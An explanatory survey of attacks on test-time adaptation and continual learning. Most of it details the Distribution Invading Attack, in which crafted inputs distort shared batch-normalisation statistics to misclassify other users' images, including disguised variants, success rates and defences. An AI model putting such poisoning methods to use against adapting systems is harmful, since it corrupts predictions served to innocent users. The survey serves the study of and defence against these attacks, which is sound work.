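# Attacks on test-time adaptation and continual learning

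## How models adapt and keep learning, and where an attacker can intervene

Test-time adaptation (TTA) methods change a trained machine-learning model while it is in use, based on the unlabelled inputs that people submit. Continual learning, an older practice, trains one model on a sequence of tasks while trying to keep what it learned earlier. By contrast, developers usually train a model once, fix its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and then only run it. A malicious input to a fixed model can at most cause a wrong answer to that input. With TTA or continual learning, it can also alter the answers that other people get, either at once or long afterwards.

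Most of the experiments are on image classifiers, where the mechanics are easiest to follow. Language models that take training steps on their prompts work on the same principle.

### Why let a deployed model change

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each class, say 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". If its weights are frozen, these probabilities depend only on the picture, so two users who send the same picture get the same answer regardless of what anyone else has sent.

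A model's accuracy falls when images stop resembling its training data, because of fog, a dirty lens or a new camera. Researchers call this distribution shift, and they mostly measure its effect with three sets of deliberately corrupted images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which is based on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, each at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C does the same to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller pictures in ten classes, and CIFAR-100-C is the version with 100 classes.

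None of this damage is malicious. Hendrycks and Dietterich state that their benchmark measures average performance on common corruptions, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst small change an attacker could find. Attack studies use the same images because the developers of TTA methods report their results on them. In a typical experiment, innocent users send corrupted pictures, and the attacker's inputs are mixed in with theirs.

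### Recomputing the batch statistics

A neural network passes each picture through many layers, and each layer turns one set of numbers, the activations, into another. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, added a step that keeps those numbers in a steady range. For each channel (one feature that the layer computes), the network takes the mean μ and the variance σ² of the activations over a batch, meaning the group of inputs it processes together. It then rescales every activation x:

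$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad y = \gamma\hat{x}+\beta$$

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learns during training. In image networks, the mean and variance are computed over every position in every image in the batch.

During training, therefore, each picture's output depends on the other pictures in its batch. Ioffe and Szegedy accepted this during training, but once the network is in use, they wrote, "we want the output to depend only on the input, deterministically". So their finished network uses a mean and variance fixed in advance from the training data.

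Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, reversed that choice by recomputing μ and σ² on each incoming batch. A batch of foggy pictures, for example, carries information about the fog. They observed that deployed systems already group inputs into batches of hundreds or thousands because the hardware runs more efficiently that way. Their method changes one line of code, needs no labels, and leaves every learned weight unchanged.

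The gain can be large. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on ImageNet-C. Its accuracy rose from 39.2% with frozen statistics to 50.7% with statistics from the corrupted images, and eight images at a time were enough for 48.6%. For small batches they blended the old and new estimates:

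$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

In this formula, μ_s is the mean from training, μ_t is the mean of the n test images, and N is a number the operator picks. The variance is estimated the same way. With N = 16 and n = 8, the test images supply a third of the estimate. Schneider and colleagues chose N for accuracy, but it also determines how much inputs from untrusted users affect the estimate.

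Changing one input in a batch can alter how the model normalises the others. Suppose that four pictures produce activations of 1, 2, 2 and 3 in one channel. The mean is 2 and the variance 0.5, so the last picture's normalised value is 1.41. If an input with an activation of 10 replaces one of the 2s, the mean rises to 4 and the variance to 12.5. The last picture's value drops to −0.28, slightly below average, although the picture itself is unchanged. A real network repeats this step in layer after layer. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, built the first attack on a shared batch around this dependence.

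The method has limits that affect how widely such an attack applies. Nado and colleagues found that it gave mixed results with pre-trained models and weaker results on natural kinds of shift. Schneider and colleagues found that a very large network pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images did slightly worse with adapted statistics than without them. Many newer architectures, especially transformers, mostly use layer normalisation, which computes the mean and variance separately for each input, so one user's picture cannot shift another's statistics in those layers.

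### Training on inputs that have no labels

The other route changes learned weights. Ordinary training relies on a loss, a number that is high when the model's answers are bad. The gradient of the loss tells us which way to adjust each weight to reduce the loss. Computing the usual loss requires correct labels, which are not available at test time, so TTA methods need a substitute.

*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019) trains a model on test pictures, using a task whose answer the system knows because it creates the task itself. Cong, He and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*. The developers first train a network with two branches on top of shared early layers. One branch names the object, and the other predicts how far the picture has been rotated (0, 90, 180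 or 270 degrees). When a test picture arrives, the system rotates it, takes a gradient step on the rotation task, and then classifies the picture with the updated shared layers. In the online version, the updates carry over to the next picture. This method is called test-time training (TTT), a name now also used for language models that take gradient steps on their prompts.

TTT requires developers to train the network specially from the start. TENT, by Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, works on almost any trained classifier, since its loss is just the uncertainty of the model's own predictions. The measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy:

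$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where p_c is the probability that the model assigns to class c. Take two classes and natural logarithms, so that the unit is the nat. A picture with probability 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog" has an entropy of 0.673 nats. At 0.9 and 0.1 the entropy is 0.325 nats. Moving from the first prediction to the second roughly halves the loss, and it does so whether the animal is a cat or a dog, since the true label appears nowhere in the formula. The derivative makes the same point: with p as the probability of "cat", dH/dp = ln((1−p)/p), which is negative when p is above one half and positive when p is below it. A downhill step on one picture always pushes towards whichever class already leads.

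This approach relies on the empirical regularity that confident predictions are more often right, which held well enough on the standard benchmarks. At the highest severity of corruption, TENT cut the error from 40.8% to 14.3% on CIFAR-10-C and from 67.2% to 37.3% on CIFAR-100-C. Recomputing the statistics alone had already cut the error to 17.3% and 42.6%, so it accounts for most of the gain. On a harder shift, where a model trained on handwritten digits had to read house numbers in street photographs, TENT raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

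*Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) compared a model's predictions with the true labels on the inputs that DeYO, a strong recent method, selects as reliable enough to learn from. Even among these inputs, only about 60–70% of the predictions were correct.

TENT updates only γ and β in the batch normalisation layers, less than 1% of the model's parameters, and takes fresh statistics from each batch. By default the system predicts before it updates, so a batch's statistics affect its own predictions, while its gradient step affects only later batches. If the operator runs the batch through again after the update, the gradient step affects that batch too. To harm a victim by distorting the statistics, an attacker needs inputs in the victim's batch, but an attacker who distorts γ and β can harm predictions on later batches without submitting anything more.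 DUA, another method that Cong and colleagues describe, takes no gradient steps but blends each new image's statistics into a running average, so those statistics also affect later predictions.

Pseudo-labelling is closely related to entropy minimisation. *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) proposed training on the class with the highest output as if it were the true label, so a picture scored 0.6 for "cat" is labelled a cat. If the label is the full set of probabilities instead of the top class, the loss becomes the same as TENT's. Pseudo-labelling therefore shares TENT's weakness, and later variants such as robust pseudo-labelling (RPL) use loss functions that are less sensitive to wrong labels.

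### Drift without an attacker, and the methods that limit it

A model that trains on its own answers can fail badly even when no attacker has tampered with its inputs. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) ran several methods on CIFAR-100-C at the highest severity, one corruption after another, without resetting the model. Gaussian noise came first and JPEG compression fifteenth. The error rates below are in per cent.

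| Method | First corruption | Last corruption | Mean of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 73.0 | 41.2 | 46.4 |
| Recomputed statistics only | 42.1 | 41.2 | 35.4 |
| Pseudo-labels | 38.1 | 64.5 | 46.2 |
| TENT | 37.2 | 90.4 | 60.9 |
| CoTTA | 40.1 | 33.5 | 32.5 |

TENT starts out best but ends far worse than no adaptation, because it trains on its early mistakes and then makes more, which it also trains on. Performance does not decline in the row with recomputed statistics, because that method carries nothing from one batch to the next.

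TENT's error can climb to 90% without any attack, so a study that attacks a long input stream also needs to report results for the same stream without the attacker. Otherwise, the measured effect of the attack will include ordinary drift. Error rates on the same benchmark also depend on the set-up. On ImageNet-C, TENT's error was 44.0% in the original paper, which averaged over all five severities, and 66.5% in later experiments by Wang, Fink and colleagues, which used only the highest severity and ran the corruptions in sequence.

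Published attacks repeatedly target three methods that try to contain the drift. One is EATA, which Niu, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022). They found that inputs with very high entropy gave unreliable gradients and could hurt the model. EATA therefore skips every input whose entropy E exceeds a threshold E₀ and weights the rest by exp(E₀ − E), so that more confident predictions count for more. It also skips inputs whose predictions closely resemble the recent average, mainly to save computation. An attacker can get past the entropy filter by designing an input that produces a confident wrong answer, and EATA will then give that input a high weight.

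CoTTA, the method in the last row of the table, keeps two copies of the model. The student takes the gradient steps. The teacher provides the pseudo-labels and the answers that users get, and its weights θ′ are a moving average of the student's weights θ:

$$\theta'_{t+1} = \alpha\,\theta'_t + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{t+1}$$

With α at 0.999, for instance, each update sets the teacher's weights to 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the student's new ones. The idea comes from *Mean teachers are better role models* (Tarvainen and Valpola, 2017), which used it to train classifiers with few labels. When the original model's confidence on an image is low, CoTTA also averages the teacher's predictions over 32 randomly altered copies of that image.

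A moving average only slows the teacher's drift, so if the student keeps moving in the wrong direction, the teacher follows. CoTTA's remaining component, random restoration, counters this by resetting each student weight to its original value with probability 0.01 after every step. After 69 steps, about half of the weights have been reset at least once. Average error on CIFAR-10-C was 20.7% with TENT, 18.3% with the teacher, 17.4% after adding the altered copies, and 16.2% after adding random restoration. However, *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that over a hundred passes through CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA's accuracy eventually fell below that of a rival technique, even with a very slow teacher (a smoothing factor of 0.9999).

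ROID pulls the whole model back towards its starting point at every step. Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2023), in *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction*, average the current weights with the original ones, θ₀:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \alpha\,\theta_t + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0$$

Subtracting θ₀ from both sides shows that the averaging multiplies the model's distance from θ₀ by α each time. Any change to the model, whether from ordinary or malicious inputs, therefore fades unless new inputs renew it. ROID also favours inputs with confident and varied predictions, and it corrects its predictions when some classes are temporarily more common. Marsden and colleagues showed on ImageNet-C that such measures matter over long periods. Every method they compared beat the frozen model with 5,000 images per corruption, but with 50,000, only very few avoided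 getting worse again or collapsing. A collapsed model predicts one class or a handful of classes whatever the image shows.

### Continual learning and its two main protections

Continual learning normally has labels, and its central problem is catastrophic forgetting. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) describes how a network trained on task A and then on task B, with no precautions, abruptly loses its skill at A because the weights that mattered for A change to suit B. In the paper's simplest demonstration, every task was to read handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled, using a different fixed shuffle for each task. Accuracy on the first task fell as the network trained on the second.

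One protection is to make important weights expensive to change. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, adds a penalty to the loss of the new task:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_B + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,d_i^2$$

Here L_B is the loss on task B, d_i is the distance that weight i has moved from its value at the end of task A, and λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. F_i, an entry of the Fisher information matrix, estimates how steeply the loss on task A rises when weight i moves. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.5 adds 1.25 to the total loss if F_i is 10 and 0.0125 if F_i is 0.1, so training on B mostly changes weights with small F_i. In the digit experiment, penalizing all weights equally preserved task A better, but the network could not learn B properly.

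Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* under the same title and again found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting but made learning new tasks slightly less efficient. EATA applies the EWC penalty to TTA. It estimates each weight's importance from a small set of ordinary, uncorrupted inputs and uses pseudo-labels where EWC would use true ones.

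The other protection is replay, which mixes old data into the new training. When a model trains on examples from all the tasks together, its weights have to fit all of them and forgetting does not occur. Kirkpatrick and colleagues objected that the store of old examples must grow with the number of tasks. In generative replay, developers avoid storing old examples by training a second model to imitate the earlier data and mixing in its output instead.

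Both protections preserve harmful learning along with useful learning. EWC resists changes to what the weights encoded after task A, including anything the model learned from data an attacker poisoned. Replay trains the model on a poisoned example again each time it draws that example from the store.

### What an attacker changes, and what an attacker knows

Evasion is the most familiar attack on a classifier. The attacker alters an input slightly so that the model misclassifies it, without changing the model's weights. Formally, the attacker looks for an x′ within a small distance ε of the original input x that maximizes the loss on the true label.

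Poisoning means supplying data that harms a model when the model learns from it. Traditionally, an attacker had to get bad examples into the training set before the model was released. Under TTA, the attacker only has to send a query, which is far easier. Cong and colleagues point out that the rest of the attack is harder, because the model usually takes one step on each input instead of many passes, other users' inputs keep updating it in other directions, only some of the weights can change, and a flood of queries might attract attention. An input that distorts only the statistics of its own batch is hard to classify, because it spoils other people's answers, as poisoning does, but has no effect after that batch.

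A backdoor is a targeted form of poisoning. The model behaves normally until an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Other attackers have simpler goals, such as raising the error rate for everyone or getting one chosen picture misclassified. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. It means little unless the reader knows that goal, because forcing one picture into a particular wrong class differs from making a model wrong more often.

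Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's current weights. A grey-box attacker knows only the initial weights or has a similar model, and prepares inputs on that surrogate, hoping they will also work on the target. A black-box attacker sees only the model's answers. A frozen model keeps its initial weights, but an adapting model's weights change with the first update, so someone who downloads the public model a service started from has white-box knowledge only until that update.

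Published labels do not always match these definitions. *R.I.P* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024) classes the attack by Cong and colleagues as white-box, but it is grey-box here because it used a surrogate trained on similar data and needed neither the target's weights nor its answers. The three levels also do not cover whether the attacker can see what other users submit. Wu and colleagues gave their attacker the current weights and read access to the benign images in the same batch, as a malicious insider might have. The attacker in *R.I.P* had neither and used a personal collection of labelled images and the answers the target returned.

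## Malicious inputs that change predictions for others in the same batch

Wu and colleagues' Distribution Invading Attack (DIA) targets a shared batch. The attacker submits a few specially prepared images, which distort the recomputed batch normalisation statistics so that the model misclassifies an ordinary user's unaltered image.

### One channel by hand

Take a batch of 200 pictures and a single channel with one activation per picture. Suppose the 190 benign pictures have activations with mean 0 and variance 1, and the attacker's ten pictures, 5% of the batch, each produce an activation of 20. The layer then computes

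$$\mu = \frac{190\times 0 + 10\times 20}{200} = 1, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{190\times 1 + 10\times 20^2}{200} - 1^2 = 19.95$$

so the standard deviation is about 4.47. A benign activation of 1, which used to lie one standard deviation above average, becomes (1 − 1)/4.47 = 0. An activation of 0 becomes −0.22, and an activation of 2 becomes 0.22. The standard deviation of the benign activations shrinks from 1 to about 0.22, so later layers have less than a quarter of the original differences to work with.

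Many image networks next replace every negative value with zero. If the benign activations follow a bell curve, and the layer's learned scale and shift don't change them, half are normally positive and pass through that step unchanged. In the distorted batch, only the activations that started above 1, about 16%, are still positive. A real image network also averages over every position in each picture, but pictures of the same size contribute equally, so the attacker's share is still 5%.

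Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) proved in *MedBN* that a single malicious value can move a mean by any amount. An extreme value also inflates the standard deviation, which limits how far the normalised activations can move. If a share f of the batch takes the same enormous value, every benign activation ends up close to −√(f/(1−f)), which is −0.23 when f is 5%. The channel then gives nearly the same output for every benign picture, so the later layers get almost no information from it about any of them.

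Blanking out channels is a crude way to cause errors. To push one picture into one chosen class, the attacker has to steer many channels at once, and calculus gives the direction. Let z_t be the normalised activation of the victim's picture and z_i that of a malicious picture whose raw activation is x_i, in a batch of n. Then

$$\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i} = -\frac{1 + z_t z_i}{n\sigma}$$

The 1 in the numerator comes from the shift in the mean, and the product z_t z_i comes from the change in the standard deviation. An appendix to the DIA paper derives the same expression but prints a minus sign instead of the plus. With n = 200 and σ = 1, raising an average malicious activation by one unit lowers the victim's by only 0.005. But the attacker controls thousands of pixels in each of several images, and the effect occurs in every normalisation layer.

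### Three goals and a two-level optimisation

Wu and colleagues consider three goals for the attacker. A targeted attack makes the model assign a chosen benign image to a chosen wrong class. An indiscriminate attack raises the error rate on all benign images in the batch. A stealthy targeted attack changes the prediction for the chosen image while keeping the other predictions correct, so that a sudden fall in accuracy does not reveal the attack.

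Each goal has its own loss, which the attacker tries to minimise. Write ℓ(x, y) for the cross-entropy of the adapted model on picture x with label y, a number that is low when the model gives y a high probability. The three losses are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{targeted:}\quad & \ell(x_{\text{victim}}, y_{\text{wrong}})\\
\text{indiscriminate:}\quad & -\ell(X_{\text{benign}}, y_{\text{true}})\\
\text{stealthy:}\quad & \ell(x_{\text{victim}}, y_{\text{wrong}}) + \omega\,\ell(X_{\text{others}}, y_{\text{true}})
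\end{aligned}$$

where ω sets how much the attacker cares about sparing the other pictures. The last two formulas use the true labels of other people's pictures, so the attacker must know those labels or guess them well.

The attacker faces a moving target, because any change to the malicious pictures also changes the model that will classify the victim's picture. Wu and colleagues express this as one optimisation inside another:

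$$\min_{X_{\text{mal}}} L\big(f(\cdot\,;\theta_A^*,\theta_B',\theta_F)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta_A^* = \arg\min_{\theta_A} L_{\text{TTA}}(X_B;\theta_A,\theta_B',\theta_F)$$

Here L is the attacker's choice of the three losses, X_mal is the set of malicious images, and X_B is the whole batch. The model's parameters fall into three groups: θ_B′, the statistics recomputed on the batch; θ_A, the weights that the TTA method updates (usually γ and β); and θ_F, everything that stays fixed. In the inner problem, the operator's system adapts to each batch by lowering its own loss L_TTA, such as entropy. In the outer problem, the attacker searches for images that make the adapted model fail.

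In practice, TTA methods usually take one gradient step instead of solving the inner problem, so θ_A − η∇L_TTA replaces θ_A*, where η is the learning rate. An attacker who models that step must still compute how each malicious pixel affects the operator's gradient, which means repeatedly taking the gradient of a gradient.

Wu and colleagues avoid the inner optimisation by treating θ_A as unchanged, since one small step barely changes it. Only the statistics θ_B′ then depend on the malicious images, and the attacker computes them by running the batch through the network. This leaves a single ordinary optimisation problem.

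The attacker then repeats the following routine 500 times. They combine the current malicious pictures with the benign ones, recompute the statistics, run the network, and measure the loss. They then find which way each malicious pixel should change to reduce the loss, move it by 1/255 of the brightness range in that direction, and clip any value outside the valid range. Five hundred repetitions can take a pixel from black to white and most of the way back, so the finished pictures need not resemble anything. In the paper's example, they started as random noise and still looked like noise at the end.

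At the default settings, ignoring the gradient step generally changed the attack's success rate by less than one percentage point. Wu and colleagues also ran the full two-level version, which took about ten times as long to compute. An attacker who ignores the step also doesn't need to know which TTA method the operator uses.

The attack works less well when the operator updates the model more on each batch. With five malicious images per batch on ImageNet-C, raising TENT's learning rate fivefold cut the attack's success rate from 75.7% to 52.0%, and taking five steps instead of one cut it to 58.1%. With 20 malicious images, the success rate stayed at 100% in both cases. The higher learning rate also lowered accuracy on benign images by about four percentage points on average.

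### How often the attack succeeds

The main experiments used batches of 200 images with medium corruption (severity 3). The model was a 26-layer residual network for the two CIFAR benchmarks and ResNet-50 for ImageNet-C. Wu and colleagues tested six adaptation methods. One only recomputes the statistics, and another is TENT. The other four train on pseudo-labels. One of these uses the top class as the label, one uses the full set of probabilities, and the other two are robust pseudo-labelling and conjugate pseudo-labelling, which derives its labels from the loss used in the original training.

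Each batch was one trial, with 750 trials on each CIFAR benchmark and 375 on ImageNet-C. In a targeted trial, the researchers picked a benign image and a wrong label at random, and counted a success only if the model gave the image that label. The attack success rates below are percentages.

| Benchmark | Malicious pictures out of 200 | Recomputed statistics only | TENT | Lowest of the six methods |
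|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 25.9 | 23.2 | 23.2 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20 | 55.5 | 45.7 | 45.7 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 92.8 | 83.9 | 82.9 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10 | 46.8 | 26.4 | 26.1 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20 | 93.7 | 72.8 | 71.6 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |
| ImageNet-C | 5 | 80.8 | 75.7 | 57.9 |
| ImageNet-C | 10 | 99.5 | 98.7 | 92.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With 5% malicious pictures, the attacker succeeds in 92.8 to 99.5% of trials on ImageNet-C, depending on the method, but in only 23 to 26% on CIFAR-10-C. Even 23% is far above the rate expected without an attack. The unattacked model gets about 11% of CIFAR-10-C pictures wrong, and if those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would predict the attacker's label in roughly 1% of trials.

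Wu and colleagues do not directly explain the gap between the benchmarks, but some of their other results suggest that the model's confidence plays a role. The attack succeeds more often when the corruption is more severe, which they attribute to less confident predictions. Success also varies with the type of corruption. With five malicious images and recomputed statistics on ImageNet-C, the attack succeeded in every trial on defocus blur but in only 48% of trials on brightness changes, the corruption that models handle best.

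ImageNet-C fits this pattern, because the model misclassifies nearly half of its pictures even without an attack. Its pictures are also larger, at 224 by 224 pixels rather than 32 by 32, which gives the attacker about 49 times as many values to adjust. A weak search is a less likely explanation, since a different optimisation method reached 26.3% on CIFAR-10-C, close to the standard method's 25.9%. If confidence is what matters, the attack works best on badly degraded pictures, which are the ones operators adopt TTA to handle.

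The measure for the indiscriminate attack is the error rate on benign pictures. On ImageNet-C, 10% malicious pictures raised TENT's error from 45.5% to 75.0%. The same ResNet-50 with frozen statistics gets about 60% of the benign pictures wrong, so an operator under this attack would have done better not to adapt at all. With 5% malicious pictures, TENT's error was 62.4%, which already cancelled the benefit of adapting. The damage was also smaller on CIFAR-10-C, where 20% malicious pictures raised TENT's error from 10.5% to 27.0%.

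The stealthy version's test on CIFAR-10-C used 40 malicious images and recomputed statistics. Setting ω to 0.1 limited the accuracy loss on the other benign images to about two percentage points, while the attacker still flipped the prediction for the chosen image in more than 75% of trials. This setting lowered the attack's success rate, most of all for a wide residual network.

Smaller batches do not protect the users in them. With the malicious share fixed at 10%, a batch of ten contains one malicious picture, which was enough for a success rate of at least 99% on ImageNet-C under each of the three methods tested, and of 56 to 61% on CIFAR-10-C. Smaller batches tended to help only on CIFAR-100-C, where the attacker still succeeded in 63 to 75% of trials. Adapting to each picture separately would remove the link between users, as long as no update carries over to the next picture. Wu and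 colleagues excluded such methods for this reason, and note that they usually perform worse than methods that adapt to a whole batch.

Filtering out uncertain inputs gave mixed results. With five malicious images on ImageNet-C, ETA, which uses the same entropy filter as EATA, cut the attack's success rate to 41.3%, compared with 75.7% for TENT. With 20 malicious images on CIFAR-100-C, it raised the rate from 72.8% to 86.7%. The filter affects which images contribute to the gradient step, but the attack exploits the batch statistics, which still include every image.

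The hand-worked example of one channel also overstates how much distortion a targeted attack needs. Wu and colleagues compared the statistics of all 53 normalisation layers in ResNet-50 with and without the attack. Most layers hardly changed, and the shift was concentrated in the last few, especially layer 52. They used this finding to design one of their defences. Together, their defences lowered the attack's success rate but did not reliably stop an attacker who sends more images.

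### Malicious pictures that look ordinary

An operator who inspected incoming pictures could reject obvious noise. Wu and colleagues therefore also tried pictures that a person would probably let through.

The first approach was to start from ordinary corrupted photographs and limit how much any pixel could change. At a limit of 8/255 of the brightness range, the altered pictures are almost indistinguishable from the originals. The attacker still reached nearly 100% success on ImageNet-C, but needed 32 malicious pictures per batch, compared with about 16 without the limit. With a looser limit of 32/255, five malicious pictures did about as well as five unrestricted ones.

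They also hid the attack in fake weather. When the other users' pictures contain snow, the attacker adds artificial snowflakes to clean photographs and adjusts their strength and direction to make the attack work. For fog, the attacker adjusts the random pattern that produces the haze. With 20 such pictures per batch on ImageNet-C, the attack's success rate across the six methods ranged from 60 to 68% for snow and from 72 to 84% for fog.

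The same number of unrestricted pictures succeeded every time, so the disguise lowers the attack's success rate. Wu and colleagues observed that people would find it hard to tell the disguised pictures from the rest of the batch, which makes a human reviewer a weak safeguard here, although these experiments did not include automatic detectors.

### Models without batch normalisation

If a model has no batch normalisation layers, the attacker cannot use shared statistics and has to affect other predictions through the weight updates. The one-level shortcut leaves out those updates, so it does not work on such a model.

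The paper tests only one attack on such a model, and it is much simpler than DIA. Wu and colleagues attacked a TTT network with group normalisation, which, like layer normalisation, computes its statistics within each picture. The attacker submits ordinary pictures turned upside down to corrupt the network's rotation task. The system treats every picture it receives as upright, so the rotation labels it creates for these pictures are all off by 180 degrees, and the gradient step trains the shared layers on wrong labels.

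| Rotated pictures out of 200 | Error on benign pictures, no attack (%) | Error with the attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 | 18.8 |
| 20 | 14.5 | 21.0 |
| 40 | 14.5 | 25.4 |

The dataset is given as CIFAR-10-C in the text but ImageNet-C in the table's caption. CIFAR-10-C is much more likely, because the error without an attack is 14.5%.

To carry out this attack, the attacker only needs to know that the system trains on rotations and submit upside-down pictures. This takes no optimisation and no access to the weights or anyone else's input. On CIFAR-10-C, ten upside-down pictures raised this network's error by 4.4 points, while ten malicious pictures from the optimised indiscriminate attack raised TENT's by 4.7. The comparison is rough because the two networks differ, and with 40 malicious pictures the optimised attack did clearly more damage (16.5 points against 10.9).

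Removing batch normalisation therefore does not make an adapting model safe, but this test did not measure whether an attacker could make such a model assign a chosen picture to a chosen class. Wu and colleagues also did not attack a model that uses layer normalisation and minimises entropy, which would be closer to many newer systems.

### Does the attacker know too much?

The attacker in the main experiments can learn the model's current weights and read other users' pictures, which someone who uploads photographs to a web service normally cannot do. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* argues that the danger may be overstated when attacks rest on such strong assumptions. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) lists the lack of access to other users' data as one of the realistic constraints on an attacker. Park and colleagues, whose main attacker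 also knows the labels of the pictures in the batch, describe their study as a worst-case analysis.

In the first version of their paper, Wu and colleagues conceded that full knowledge of the batch might be hard to obtain, for instance because some users keep their pictures secret. In the published version, they tested an attacker who cannot see the benign pictures. This attacker takes random pictures from the training set, adds noise like the noise in the victim's picture, and uses this imitation batch to prepare the malicious inputs.

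In a further test, the attacker did not know which batch the victim's picture would land in, so chance determined how many malicious pictures ended up in that batch and which ones. Wu and colleagues made all the malicious pictures identical so that it would not matter which ones ended up there. The table gives targeted success rates under TENT, in per cent, on ImageNet-C pictures with Gaussian noise.

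| Malicious pictures out of 200 | Attacker reads the batch | Attacker uses an imitation batch | Imitation batch, random grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92 | 52 | 44 |
| 10 | 100 | 92 | 92 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The number of malicious pictures in the last column is an average. When only the statistics were recomputed, attacks with five malicious pictures succeeded 92%, 64% and 60% of the time in the three set-ups, and attacks with ten succeeded every time.

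Seeing other people's inputs helps an attacker who can place only a few pictures in the batch, but matters little to one who can place 10% of it. This partly answers the objection, but the evidence is narrow. With 5,000 ImageNet-C pictures per corruption, there were only 25 batches of Gaussian noise, so each batch accounts for four percentage points of the success rate. Gaussian noise was also one of the easier corruptions to exploit under TENT, where five malicious pictures succeeded in 92% of trials, compared with 75.7% across all 15 corruption types. There was no such test for the indiscriminate attack or on CIFAR-10-C, where the attacker was already much less successful.

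These tests also leave the attacker with access to data that a real attacker might lack. The attacker needs a copy of the victim's picture because the loss still depends on it. Having a copy is plausible for a published photograph but much less so for a private scan. The imitation batch came from ImageNet's training set, which is public, but a company's own training data usually is not.

The attacker also needs many pictures if the service groups them at random. To have an average of ten malicious pictures in the victim's batch, the attacker must supply 5% of everything the service receives during the period when the victim's picture might arrive. If the service handles 100,000 pictures in that time, the attacker must send 5,000 copies of the same image, which an operator could catch with a simple check for duplicates.

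The one assumption Wu and colleagues did not relax is that the attacker knows the model's weights. They expect the attack to be harder without the architecture and parameters, and suggest that an attacker could compensate by preparing the malicious images on several models at once. How much the assumption matters depends on the adaptation method. A system that only recomputes statistics never changes its weights, so if its operator started from a public model, anyone who can identify and download that model will always know the system's weights. The ImageNet experiments used downloaded public models, and recomputing statistics was the easiest of the six methods to attack in almost every test.

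Under TENT and the pseudo-label methods, the attacker started each trial from the latest weights. The shortcut gives some indication of how older weights would affect the attack, because it prepares pictures for weights that are one step out of date. This lag made almost no difference at the default learning rate, but at five times that rate, with five malicious pictures on ImageNet-C, it reduced success by up to 27 points. An attacker who used the original public weights would be behind by every step the system had taken since deployment.

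## Replacing the batch average with the median, and related defences

Wu and colleagues tested three defences against their own attack. One replaces the model, and the other two limit how far the current batch can move the normalisation statistics. Park and colleagues later changed how the normalisation layer computes those statistics.

### Sturdier models and blended statistics

The first defence starts from an adversarially trained network. Developers alter each training picture to raise the loss, as an evasion attacker would, and train the network to label the altered picture correctly. Wu and colleagues expected such a network to tolerate distorted statistics better because the altered pictures distort them during training. On ImageNet-C, two adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 lowered the targeted attack's success rate by about 80 percentage points when eight of the 200 pictures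 in a batch were malicious. With 32 malicious pictures, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time.

Without adaptation, these two models were about ten points less accurate on corrupted images than the ordinary ResNet-50, but recomputing the batch statistics eliminated the difference. On CIFAR-100-C, adversarially trained models remained less accurate than the ordinary one even with adaptation.

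The second defence mixes the statistics from training, which the attacker cannot touch, with those of the test batch:

$$\bar{\mu} = \tau\mu_s + (1-\tau)\mu_t, \qquad \bar{\sigma}^2 = \tau\sigma_s^2 + (1-\tau)\sigma_t^2$$

Schneider and colleagues used the same blend to steady the estimates from small batches. In this formula, τ is the weight of the training statistics. The paper's text gives it the opposite meaning, with τ = 0 ignoring the test batch and τ = 1 ignoring the training data. The results fit the formula, since the attack succeeds less often as τ rises and accuracy on corrupted pictures eventually falls, as expected if the training statistics were gaining weight. An appendix also describes τ = 1 as using the training statistics alone.

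Wu and colleagues recommend τ = 0.6, so the test batch supplies 40% of the estimate. Accuracy on ImageNet-C starts to fall only above that value. With an adversarially trained model and 20 malicious images, this setting reduced the attack's success rate to about 20%.

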